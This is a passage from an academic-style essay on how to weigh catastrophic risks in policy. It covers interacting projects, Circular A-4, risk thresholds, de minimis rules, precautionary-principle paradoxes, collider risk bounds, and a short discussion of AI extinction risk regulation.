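| Climate change | 4% | 4.8% |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% |

Each of the seven projects passes the usual cost-benefit test, but the best policy is to avert only five of the catastrophes and leave out climate change and earthquakes. Once society has averted the other five, averting climate change is worth about 3.4% of consumption, less than its 4% cost, and averting earthquakes is worth about 0.8%, less than its 1% cost. The main reason is that averting some catastrophes makes people richer in the future, so a given percentage loss from another does less harm to their welfare.

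The inputs are too rough to support a case against climate policy, and with a risk aversion of 4, the same inputs put climate change among the catastrophes worth averting. But the example does show that large projects compete with one another even when each is worthwhile alone. In this model, a project that fails the usual test never becomes worthwhile in combination with others, so judging projects separately can approve too many of them but never too few.

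This is a problem for the usual way of applying cost-benefit analysis, but evaluating the catastrophes together solves it. The problem is harder for anyone who wants to exempt catastrophes from trade-offs, because a rule that no cost is too high to avert a catastrophe would require society to avert all seven.

### The dispute over Circular A-4

American agencies assess their regulations one at a time. Their instructions come from Circular A-4, a guide to regulatory analysis that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 2003. If scientific uncertainty is too great to assign probabilities, the 2003 version allows an agency to present a range of plausible scenarios, along with any evidence about which is most likely. Farber objects that the Circular doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them.

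In 2022 Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment that would have required agencies to quantify catastrophic risks and include them in the cost-benefit analysis. Agencies would also have had to defend their decisions in words, because the results can depend heavily on fat tails and tiny probabilities.

Phillips-Robins considered replacing cost-benefit analysis with the precautionary principle and rejected the idea for three reasons. Cost-benefit analysis is so entrenched that replacing it is politically unrealistic. The precautionary principle gives little guidance when there are catastrophic risks on both sides, as with research on new pathogens, which might prevent the next pandemic or cause it. The principle's usual justification, that nobody can put probabilities on such events, is mistaken.

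This last reason relies on an argument from the economist Milton Friedman. People who say they cannot estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway still take the subway to work, so they must consider the chance negligible. Policymakers also have to choose, because doing nothing is a choice, and each choice implies a bet about costs and benefits.

The argument proves less than Phillips-Robins needs. Suppose a regulator who weighs expected losses refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that might prevent a loss of $1 trillion. The refusal implies that the regulator believes the measure would lower the probability of the loss by less than 1 in 1,000. It doesn't show whether the regulator would put the reduction at 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 billion, and the regulator may have no view. An analyst who needs a more exact number for a cost-benefit analysis has to get it from another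 source.

Farber takes the lack of probabilities more seriously. If two models of a situation give completely different answers, it may be sensible to conclude that nobody understands it, and it is reasonable to dislike such situations. One method he discusses takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, with a weight α on the worst. If one model predicts a harm of $1 billion and another $10 billion, and the agency is otherwise neutral about risk, then with an α of 0.7 it would treat the harm as $7.3 billion. An α of 1 would be maximin. The method needs no probabilities for the two models, but somebody has to choose α, and at 0.3 the harm would count as only $3.7 billion.

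#### The 2023 revision and its reversal

OMB's April 2023 draft revision of the Circular encouraged analysts, in a footnote, to consider whether a regulation involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. The draft also suggested analysing some uncertain regulations as options, and warned that delay can be especially costly when a regulation protects against irreversible harm. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023) noted that the draft recommended options analysis only for a narrow range of cases, such as those involving endangered species or exhaustible resources.

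Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, welcomed the footnote but wanted much more. They asked OMB to require agencies to consider long-run effects, to include very unlikely catastrophes explicitly among the costs and benefits, and to explain how to identify irreversible outcomes and value options. They also favoured a discount rate of zero for irreversible harms, arguing that nobody can invest a resource that no longer exists.

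They were less convincing in praising the British Green Book for building catastrophic risk into its discount rate. The Green Book adds to the rate the chance of a disaster that would wipe out the returns from every policy, so a higher chance of disaster gives the future less weight. This makes sense for a road or a school, which would be useless after such a disaster, but it does nothing to encourage policies that would prevent one.

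The final version appeared in November 2023. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), it dropped the 2003 Circular's default assumption that society is neutral about risk and showed agencies how to adjust for risk aversion, using a figure equivalent to a risk aversion of 1.4. At that figure, a 1% chance of losing half of all consumption is as bad as a certain loss of about 0.8%, compared with 0.5% under risk neutrality. A 1% chance of losing 99% is as bad as a certain loss of about 12%, compared with 1%. Large losses would therefore have counted for much more than before, but still for a finite amount. The formula still has Weitzman's problem, because utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, but the expected loss would become infinite only with a fatter tail than the one in the earlier example.

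The new Circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most other rules from January 2025. An OMB memorandum of February 12, 2025 rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 version. The White House's list of OMB memoranda shows no later one on the Circular up to June 24, 2026, so the 2003 version is still in force. Cordes (2026), one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, judges in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the older version is still useful but that a revision would have improved it.

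For distant catastrophes, the change in the discount rate may matter most. Cordes gives the 2003 Circular's default rate as 7%, while the 2023 version used 2%. A loss of $1 trillion a century from now counts as about $1.2 billion today at a constant 7% a year, and about $138 billion at 2%.

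## How small a risk of catastrophe may be accepted?

Anyone who exempts catastrophe from trade-offs must specify which probabilities of it trigger the exemption, because almost every action carries some chance of catastrophe. An analyst who instead treats catastrophe as a finite loss doesn't need a fixed threshold, because the acceptable probability depends on what people gain by taking the risk.

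Philosophers call this the problem of risk. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, finds an early version in Robert Nozick's 1974 discussion of natural rights. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised it in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) against theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In their example, a skier is endangering several people's lives. Someone could save them by killing the skier, but does not know whether the skier is endangering them on purpose. If it is always wrong to kill a person who threatens others by accident, how sure must the rescuer be that the skier is acting intentionally?

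Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory that gives one consideration lexical priority over another. Applied to catastrophe, the possible answers are:

- Zero tolerance: any probability above zero triggers the priority.
- Maximal tolerance: only certainty triggers it.
- A risk threshold: only a probability above some fixed limit triggers it.

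The lexical rule as it stands has zero tolerance for any risk of catastrophe. Huemer points out that nearly every possibility has some probability on the evidence people have, so the rule forbids almost everything. A new railway, for example, might carry the first case of a deadly plague to the capital. Under maximal tolerance, avoiding catastrophe takes priority only when the catastrophe is certain. Since nothing is ever quite certain, the priority never applies, and a large enough gain could justify a 99% chance of catastrophe.

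A threshold avoids both extremes but creates a combination problem. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000, and an agency is considering two unrelated projects, each with a 9 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and a very large gain. Each project is within the limit, so the agency may approve it. If it approves both, the chance of catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.000009)² ≈ 0.000018

or 18 in a million, nearly twice the limit. The agency may therefore do either but not both, although neither project makes the other more dangerous or less useful.

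This conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The principle does not apply when doing one makes it wrong to do the other. For example, a bomb disposal officer may be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. The agency's projects are not connected in this way.

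A threshold can also require an agency to buy two measures together that it would reject separately. Suppose the agency must buy any safety measure that lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 10 in a million, whatever the cost, and weighs smaller reductions against their cost. Two expensive measures that each lower the chance by 9 in a million might both fail the cost-benefit test, yet the agency would have to buy them as a package because their combined reduction exceeds the threshold.

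Huemer's solution is to give up lexical priority. If a catastrophe that is sure to happen counts against an act with some finite weight W, then a probability p of that catastrophe counts with weight p × W. This is the pL of cost-benefit analysis, and W can be as large as anyone likes.

### Limits on whole plans and lifetimes

A defender of thresholds could apply the limit to everything the agency does, instead of to each project. Each project would then be right only if the other did not go ahead, and the conflict with Huemer's principle would disappear.

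Huemer objects that such a limit would shut down the courts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to punish someone known to be innocent. Suppose no one may take more than a 1% risk of punishing an innocent person, and courts use the extremely cautious standard of convicting only when the chance of innocence is no more than 1 in 100,000, a thousandth of that limit. If they convicted a million defendants with exactly that chance of innocence, about ten would be innocent, and the chance that none was would be only about 1 in 22,000. A 1% limit on the whole system would therefore forbid these convictions.

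The objection is weaker when the catastrophe is human extinction. Most people accept a justice system that will punish a few innocent people, because the alternative is no justice system. But few would accept a set of projects that was almost certain to end humanity, however small the risk from each one, so in this case people seem to want a limit on the total risk.

Deciding whose risks belong in the total is harder. If an agency counts only its own, 200 governments could each stay within a lifetime limit of 1 in 100,000 while together imposing a risk of about 1 in 500. If it counts everyone's, it may have to reject an excellent project because of a risk another country took the day before. Huemer finds the same difficulty with juries. If jurors had to count the risks they took in earlier trials, members of the same jury might need different standards of proof.

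A further difficulty is whether to count past risks. Suppose the agency completes its first project and no catastrophe follows. The second project's own risk is only 9 in a million, which is below the limit. If the agency adds the first project's risk, it will reject the second because of a danger that has passed. If it counts only future risks, it will approve the second project, then a third, and so on. Over 100,000 such projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 59%.

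The agency could avoid this by dividing up its lifetime allowance of risk at the start. To get the largest total gain from a fixed allowance, it should approve projects whose gain per unit of risk exceeds a threshold that is roughly the same for every project. This threshold is the shadow price of the limit. Assessing whole lifetimes therefore removes the combination problem, but the agency will then use a cost-benefit test to choose between projects, and only the size of the allowance will remain outside the trade-offs.

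Another proposal limits the risk to each person instead of the total. Huemer tests it on a soldier in a just war who may not expose any innocent person to more than a 10% risk of death. The soldier can end the war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in the ten cities has more than a 10% chance of dying, so the rule permits destroying a city but not shooting the man. A limit on individual risk does not depend on the number of victims, which is a large part of what makes an event a catastrophe.

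### Ignoring very small risks

In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) argues that lexical priorities can give sensible guidance about risk using two tools from decision theory. One is the list of utilities described earlier, with deaths first and headaches second. The other is de minimis risk, which is risk so small that a decision-maker may ignore it.

In Martin Smith's version of the proposal, the decision-maker strikes out every outcome with a probability below the de minimis threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compares the average lists in dictionary order. Suppose a drive to buy painkillers for a friend has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, and the threshold is 1 in 5 million. The drive then scores (0, 0), as if it were safe. Leaving the friend with a headache scores (0, −1), so the drive is permissible.

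Ignoring risks below a threshold is a good answer to the charge that lexical priority forbids ordinary life, but it does not solve the combination problem. With a threshold of 10 in a million, an agency could ignore the risk from either of the two projects but not the 18 in a million from both. Like a chance constraint, a threshold also ignores differences between the risks below it.

Smith identifies a deeper problem, which is that the answer depends on how people describe the outcomes. In one example, someone is thinking of giving a friend with a headache a pill from a pile of 10 million identical pills, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. The threshold is again 1 in 5 million.

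- If "a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million. This is above the threshold, so handing over a pill is wrong.
- If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million. All ten fall below the threshold, so handing over a pill is permissible.
- If every pill in the pile is a separate outcome, they all fall below the threshold. There is nothing left to average, and the procedure gives no answer.

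Lee-Stronach's remedy is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less likely than the act's most likely outcome, so at least one outcome always remains. But which outcomes are ignored still depends on how they are described. If all the painkillers count as one outcome, each poisoned pill is about 10 million times less likely and is ignored. The poisoned pills can't be ignored if each painkiller counts separately, because every pill is then equally likely.

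Lee-Stronach has also defended a different approach with Seth Lazar. *Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) uses orthodox expected utility, and Smith describes its key assumption as a limit on how much the lesser harms can add up to. Such a limit implies a risk threshold, so no one has to choose one separately. If ordinary gains can never total more than G and a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, no gain can justify a probability of catastrophe above G/L. If L is 100,000 times G, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.

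The combination problem disappears as well. Each of the two projects has an expected loss of 0.9G, so either is worth approving on its own if it would bring a gain of 0.95G. But once the agency has approved one, the other can add at most 0.05G, which is far less than its expected loss. Whether the agency should approve one project therefore depends on whether the other goes ahead. This solution has the same drawback that Smith found in letting each further headache count for less. A second great benefit must count for very little, even if it saves people from just as much pain as the first.

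### Risks that would need explaining

Smith prefers to keep the de minimis threshold and change what it measures. On this view, people may ignore an outcome that is sufficiently abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation if it happened. A fatal accident on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car is abnormal, because people would look for a cause, such as a failed brake or a pedestrian who ran into the road. But a random draw that produces one pill instead of another needs no such explanation.

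Smith gives every possibility a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal. The degree for "X or Y" is the lower of the two degrees:

ab(X or Y) = min(ab(X), ab(Y))

Probabilities add up, so dividing an outcome into smaller pieces makes each piece less likely, but it does not necessarily make each piece more abnormal. Suppose someone spends an hour unprotected in a ward full of contagious patients and has an 80% chance of infection. Infection in any particular second is very unlikely, but it would need no special explanation, so the visitor must still take it into account. The ten poisoned pills likewise remain in the calculation however finely the outcomes are divided. Smith proves that once the outcomes are described in enough detail, adding more detail no longer changes the verdicts.

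The rule has odd results for small risks. It permits driving to treat someone's headache when the drive has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, but forbids giving them a painkiller from a pile in which one pill in a billion is poisoned, even though the pill is a hundred times safer than the drive. Most people would want the headache treated in both cases.

The results for large risks are worse. Because "X or Y" takes the lower of the two degrees, any number of negligible risks is negligible in combination. This removes the combination problem, but only by allowing large combined risks to be ignored. The committee that approved 10,000 projects, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, may ignore the 63% chance of at least one disaster if every one of those disasters would need a special explanation. Smith acknowledges that the theory can class a probable outcome as negligible, calls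 this "troubling", and suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high. A stricter threshold would help only if it meant that the committee could no longer ignore some of the individual disasters.

Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson also object that someone who ignores a possible disaster may choose an option that is no better than another in any circumstances and worse if the disaster happens. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* replies that ordinary expected utility can break ties between such options. But this works only for exact ties. If the more dangerous option paid one dollar more in normal circumstances, Smith's theory would permit it.

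Lundgren and Stefánsson also hold that nobody should ignore the most extreme risks. Smith answers with an example from the philosopher Dylan Balfour. A shopper is choosing between two grocery shops, and the road to one passes diplomatic buildings. A collision there might delay an envoy on the way to urgent peace talks and so lead to nuclear war. Smith thinks that taking this risk into account might lead the shopper to choose the worse shop, and that a sensible theory must let people ignore it.

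Expected utility may already justify ignoring very small risks, without a further rule. If a shopping trip raised the chance of war by 1 in 10¹⁸, and a war would kill 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 8 billionths of a life. At $10 million a life, that is worth 8 cents, which a shopper could reasonably ignore. Counting future generations would make the figure much larger, but it would also increase the benefit of any trip that made war slightly less likely.

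### The impossibility results

Peterson (2006) formalized objections like these in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proving that two versions of the principle, used as rules for choosing between acts that might be fatal, conflict with conditions that any reasonable decision rule should meet.

Under the stricter version, the act with the lower chance of a fatal outcome is always better, and acts with equal chances are equally good. Suppose two farming policies each have a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, one has a 90% chance of a good harvest and the other a 10% chance. The first is obviously better, but this version of the principle ranks them equally. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that this conflict remains even if people cannot compare all the probabilities or values involved. The conflict is easy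 to avoid, however, because a defender can drop the requirement that equally dangerous acts are equally good, as Stewart notes. Bartha and DesRoches's lexical rule already omits this requirement and uses ordinary gains to break ties.

Stefánsson's 2019 theorems are harder to escape because they concern the exceptions most defenders of the principle want. They rely on a trade-off condition, which says that at least some increases in the chance of catastrophe are worth accepting for a good enough improvement in the prospects of ordinary goods. Peterson had assumed that the improvement could exactly balance the risk. Daniel Steel objected that nobody could identify an exact balance using only rough categories such as "some evidence" and "minimal evidence". Stefánsson's condition avoids this objection because it requires only that the improvement be enough to justify the risk.

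#### Ignoring small differences

Suppose an agency always chooses the safer of two plans unless their risks of catastrophe differ by less than 1 in a million, in which case it chooses the one with the larger gain.

| Plan | Chance of catastrophe, per million | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5.0 | 100 |
| Y | 5.6 | 110 |
| Z | 6.2 | 120 |

The agency prefers Y to X, because the difference in risk is only 0.6 in a million and Y has the larger gain. It prefers Z to Y for the same reason. Transitivity then requires it to prefer Z to X. But Z is riskier than X by 1.2 in a million, so the agency must prefer X.

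Stefánsson proves that this happens to any rule that combines the trade-off condition with such an exception, provided the chance of catastrophe can rise far enough to trigger the principle. For example, an agency that relaxes a safety standard in small steps may end up with a risk it would have refused to take in one step.

#### Ignoring risks below a threshold

A rule that ignores all risks below a threshold can satisfy transitivity, but it violates a condition that Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. This condition says that if two plans can be divided into matching parts, and each part of the second is at least as good as the matching part of the first, then the second plan as a whole should be at least as good as the first. For example, someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in every season should prefer living in Boston all year.

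The condition applies only when the parts do not affect one another. A person might enjoy a few drinks on any given evening and still prefer a year without alcohol to a year of drinking every night, because the harm builds up.

Suppose a country has two regions and must choose a pesticide for each. In either region, the old pesticide brings a gain of 100 and has a 4 in a million chance of causing a national catastrophe, while the new one brings a gain of 130 and has a 6 in a million chance. The risks are independent, and the limit is 10 in a million. Both pesticides are within the limit in each region, so the new one is better in each region considered separately. But if used in both regions, the old pesticide has a total risk of about 8 in a million and the new one about 12 in a million, which is over the limit, so the old one is better for the country as a whole.

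A finite price avoids this conflict. The new pesticide is better in each region and in the country as a whole if L is below 15 million, and the old one is better in all three if L is above that.

Stefánsson accepts that breaking sub-alternative dominance may not be irrational in the way that circular preferences are. But it creates a practical problem, because a regulator could not safely judge each chemical when a farmer applied to use it and would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever submit.

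#### Rejecting the trade-off condition

Steel told Stefánsson that he thinks the results show which principles of standard decision theory a defender of the precautionary principle must reject. Rejecting the trade-off condition would avoid both theorems. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, had already objected to Peterson's version, arguing that catastrophes and ordinary goods may have no common measure.

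Stefánsson replies that people can often compare goods that have no exact rate of exchange. Perhaps nobody can say how much pleasure makes up for a given loss of freedom, but a life with a great deal of pleasure and a little freedom can still be better than one with hardly any pleasure and slightly more freedom. Boyer-Kassem seems to be making the stronger claim that no improvement in ordinary goods could make up for any increase in the chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson finds this too implausible to discuss at length.

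Rejecting the trade-off condition is consistent, but it defeats the purpose of the exceptions, which defenders introduced so that a large gain could justify a slightly higher risk. Without the condition, no gain can do that, and the principle returns to zero tolerance.

### The RHIC collider

Regulators and scientists sometimes have to choose a number for the largest risk of catastrophe they will accept. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, some people worried that it might destroy the Earth. In the scenario that physicists took most seriously, collisions would create a "killer strangelet", a particle of a hypothetical kind of matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but two groups also looked for evidence that did not rest on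 theory alone. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, so if these collisions could create dangerous strangelets, they should already have destroyed the Moon or made stars explode more often than they do.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent multiplied each upper bound on the probability of catastrophe by the world's population, then about 6 billion.

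| Evidence | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Rate of exploding stars | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, more cautious assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper bounds, not estimates, and the true probability may well be zero. But some of the physicists presented the bounds as sufficient reassurance. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues said a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", a remark they withdrew after Kent criticised it. Dar and colleagues, who studied exploding stars, wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At their upper bound, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about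 63%.

Kent proposes testing a bound by asking whether people would go ahead if they knew the true risk was that high. No government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing all six billion people then alive has the same expected death toll, and since most people are averse to risk, it should be at least as unacceptable. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But without some such calculation, it is hard to see how anyone could distinguish a small risk of killing everyone from an equally small risk of killing one person.

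Kent derived an acceptable limit from existing policy. Britain's radiation protection board required operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk to the people most exposed until it was below 1 in a million a year. An accident at such a site would typically kill about five people. Killing everyone is about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit on global catastrophe would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent then included future generations. If 10 billion people were alive at any one time for the next billion years, each living for a century, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit would fall to 10⁻²² a year.

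These limits are so low that the combination problem hardly matters. A million activities could each carry a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ a year for a thousand years, and the total risk would still be about 1 in a million. Critics told Kent that such standards were utopian and would halt progress. Kent answered that nobody had tried very hard to meet them, and that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have lowered the bounds for RHIC considerably.

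Several people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent puts that natural risk at roughly 1 in a billion a year, but doubts that the existence of one risk justifies another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

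According to an interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, had decided against testing the bomb if the chance of global catastrophe proved to be more than 3 in a million. That threshold is 3 billion times as high as Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵. The difference may partly be because Compton was weighing the risk against losing a world war, while Kent was weighing it against learning more about physics. The physicist Hans Bethe thought that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large as an estimate of the risk.

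That comparison supports an objection, which Kent considers, that nobody can say how much risk is acceptable without counting the benefits. Kent calls this partly fair. The judgement that RHIC could not go ahead if it would kill 120 people already takes its benefits into account. But a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ may be too strict, because the chance that basic research leads to a discovery that saves a great many lives could easily be higher than that. Kent adds that an argument from benefits could show only that the risk was justified, whereas the public had heard that it was negligible.

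The objection goes further than Kent allows. Kent's limits come from multiplying probabilities by deaths, so they already treat extinction as a finite loss. If extinction counts as the loss of 6 billion lives, the bound from exploding stars implies at most 120 expected deaths, and a sufficiently valuable experiment could justify that. If it counts as the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, the same bound allows up to 2 billion expected deaths, more than any plausible experiment could justify.

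## Where does catastrophe begin, and what if every option risks one?

Kent's limits concerned the death of everyone on Earth, which is plainly a catastrophe. But many harms that governments try to prevent come in degrees, so a rule that exempts catastrophes from trade-offs needs a harm threshold to mark where catastrophe begins. Bartha and DesRoches's lexical rule leaves its users to set that threshold. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that every way of setting it leads to one of three problems: a trivial difference in harm has an enormous effect, choices can go round in a circle, or no option is permissible.

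### One more patient

Stefánsson's main example is a government deciding whether to lock down the economy early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose it regards 2,000 extra patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its health advisers agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 1,999, and its economists expect a lockdown to cost $50 billion. The government is about to keep the economy open when another expert predicts 2,000 patients. Everyone considers this expert unreliable, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance the prediction is right.

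If a lockdown would certainly keep the number below 2,000, the lexical rule now requires one, even at a cost of $50 trillion. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counted each patient as a $1 million loss, the late prediction would add only $1,000 to the expected cost of staying open.

Stefánsson argues that the lexical verdict makes sense only if the 2,000th patient is extremely important, which is implausible from society's point of view. The best reason for choosing that number would be that hospitals have exactly 1,999 beds, so one more patient would force doctors to turn someone away. That would be tragic, but each patient's average chance of going without a bed would be only 1 in 2,000. Counting each patient as worse than the last until the loss becomes infinite at 2,000 doesn't help either, because the final patient still makes an unlimited difference.

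### A vague threshold

A defender of the lexical rule could reply that no exact number marks the start of a catastrophe, just as no exact number of hairs separates a bald person from everyone else. Suppose 1,000 patients is clearly not a catastrophe, 3,000 clearly is, and one extra patient never turns a non-catastrophe into a catastrophe. The government can choose among policies numbered 0 to 2,000. Policy 0 leads to 1,000 patients, and each later policy leads to one more patient and $100 million more in economic output than the one before.

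1. Policy 1 leads to 1,001 patients, which is not a catastrophe if 1,000 is not. The government can therefore weigh the extra patient against the extra $100 million, and it prefers policy 1 to policy 0.
2. By the same reasoning, it prefers policy 2 to policy 1, policy 3 to policy 2, and so on up to policy 2,000.
3. Policy 2,000 leads to 3,000 patients, which is clearly a catastrophe. No gain can justify that, not even the extra $200 billion, so the government prefers policy 0 to policy 2,000.

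The preferences form a circle, so if all the policies are available at once, the government will prefer another policy to whichever one it chooses. This is awkward for Bartha and DesRoches, who offered their rule partly to answer the charge that precautionary rules are incoherent. A finite price avoids the circle. Each step and the whole series are worth taking at $1 million a patient, and none of them are at $150 million.

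The defender could instead say that there is a grey area, perhaps from 1,500 to 2,500 patients, where it is indeterminate whether the next policy is better. The government still needs to know what it may do when choosing between two neighbouring policies in that area. If it may choose neither, it has no permissible option. If it may choose either, it can still go all the way round the circle without breaking the rule. Saying that this too is indeterminate only postpones the question.

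Permitting either policy is the least damaging answer, because the government could avoid cycling back to a policy it had rejected by resolving never to return to one. Stefánsson replies that the ranking of public policies should depend on the policies themselves, not on what the government chose earlier.

### Extinction and the Large Hadron Collider

Human extinction may not need a vague harm threshold, because it may differ in kind from near-extinction. Stefánsson grants this for the sake of argument, although someone who measured the harm by the total number of people who ever live could see the difference as one of degree. If extinction does differ in kind, the three problems arise from its probability.

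Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics including the German biochemist Otto Rössler warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, because nature had already produced similar collisions many times. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead, but doubts that anyone could be completely certain that Rössler was wrong. If leaving the collider off carried no risk of extinction, the lexical rule would have required CERN to keep it off, however small the chance of a black hole and however valuable the experiment.

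Allowing CERN to ignore very small risks brings back the earlier difficulties. With an exact risk threshold, one more dissenting professor might raise the estimated probability just above it, and no benefit could then justify the experiment. With a vague threshold, a government can reach a risk that is clearly too high through a series of small increases. Stefánsson imagines God offering it a series of deals, each with a slightly larger economy and a slightly higher chance of extinction than the last, and the government prefers each deal to the one before.

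This version of the argument is weaker than the one about lockdowns, and Stefánsson accepts that it may be less troubling. The line between no risk and some risk is not arbitrary in the way that a line between 1,999 and 2,000 patients is. People who give survival lexical priority accept that any increase in risk outweighs any gain, so they can avoid the circle by refusing to ignore small risks. They can also question Stefánsson's assumption that extinction is only finitely bad. If that assumption is false, a tiny risk of extinction might not be a tiny difference in value. The argument has its full force only against those who want both lexical priority and permission to ignore small risks, the combination that proved problematic in Stefánsson's 2019 theorems.

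### Small steps in practice

Stefánsson largely accepts Bartha, DesRoches and Steel's defence of the lexical rule as a practical tool. The examples assume unrealistically exact forecasts, since no adviser could distinguish 1,999 future patients from 2,000. Bartha and DesRoches also hold that their rule accurately describes how people reason about precaution. If so, the trilemma may be a problem with the precautionary principle itself rather than a mistake in their model of it.

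The practical defence works well for a choice between a few very different policies, such as a full lockdown and no lockdown. It works less well when regulators can set an emission limit at almost any level, or when a dangerous technology develops in small steps.

Artificial intelligence may be a technology of this kind, and philosophers have debated how the precautionary principle would apply to it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examined the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity. They described several "survival stories" in which this does not happen, including one in which people ban the development of dangerous AI. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) doubts that the principle would lead politicians to such a ban.

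Suppose each new system adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, and the principle forbids any risk above 1 in 100. A regulator who considers one system at a time will approve each for its benefits to medicine or public services, but a regulator who considers 200 systems together will find a total risk of about 2% and forbid them. Vredenburgh points out that the principle doesn't specify which of these decisions to evaluate. The threshold is also likely to be vague, so no single additional system ever seems to cross it.

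Cappelen and colleagues agree that politics may work this way, and add that a European ban would achieve little if the United States and China carried on. But they argue that an ideal application of the principle would require a ban at some point, for two reasons. First, the accumulated risk must eventually pass any limit. Second, each year of development makes society more dependent on AI and the next year's development harder to stop, so decision-makers should count the future risks that today's choice makes more likely.

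The second reason is the better reply. The first assumes that the limit applies to the accumulated risk, but Vredenburgh says the principle leaves that open. The second gives a regulator grounds for concern about a single year's decision, though it does not show that they outweigh the benefits.

### When inaction is dangerous too

Preventing one danger can create another. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing", because they forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between. Sunstein counts a version as strong if it demands regulation of any possible threat to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The objection does not apply to weak versions, such as the one in the Rio Declaration.

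Nuclear power, for example, carries a risk of serious accidents, but a country that bans it may burn more coal and add to global warming. Strict testing of medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs but also delays drugs that would save lives. Sunstein thinks people find guidance in the principle only because they overlook some of the risks.

Arsenic in American drinking water shows how hard it can be to tell which choice is cautious. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost more than $200 million a year. It might have saved over a hundred lives a year or as few as six, and higher water bills might have led some people to switch to private wells with even more arsenic. Sunstein cites a disputed estimate that every $15 million spent on regulation leads to one death, because the spending makes people poorer. At that rate, the new limit would cause about 13 deaths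 a year, which is more than the lowest estimate of lives saved but far fewer than the highest.

Paralysis is a serious problem for a principle that any possible harm can trigger. A high harm threshold removes many of Sunstein's conflicts. For example, arsenic at either limit would not trigger a rule that applies only to catastrophes. Sunstein has also supported special precautions against the worst cases. One reason, from *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), is that politicians may delay without good cause when the costs of protection are immediate and the benefits come much later.

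#### The lowest total risk

When every option risks catastrophe, the lexical rule selects the one with the lowest total probability of catastrophe. Suppose a country that gives up nuclear power faces a 30 in a million chance of a climate catastrophe. Building new reactors would lower that to 20 in a million but add a 6 in a million chance of a nuclear catastrophe. If the two catastrophes can't both happen, the reactors lower the total risk from 30 to 26 in a million, so under this rule the country should build them.

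This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, because at least one option will have the lowest total risk. But the sum treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. If one would kill a million people and the other a billion, the country needs a rate of exchange between them, as Carmen did in the example of blood donation.

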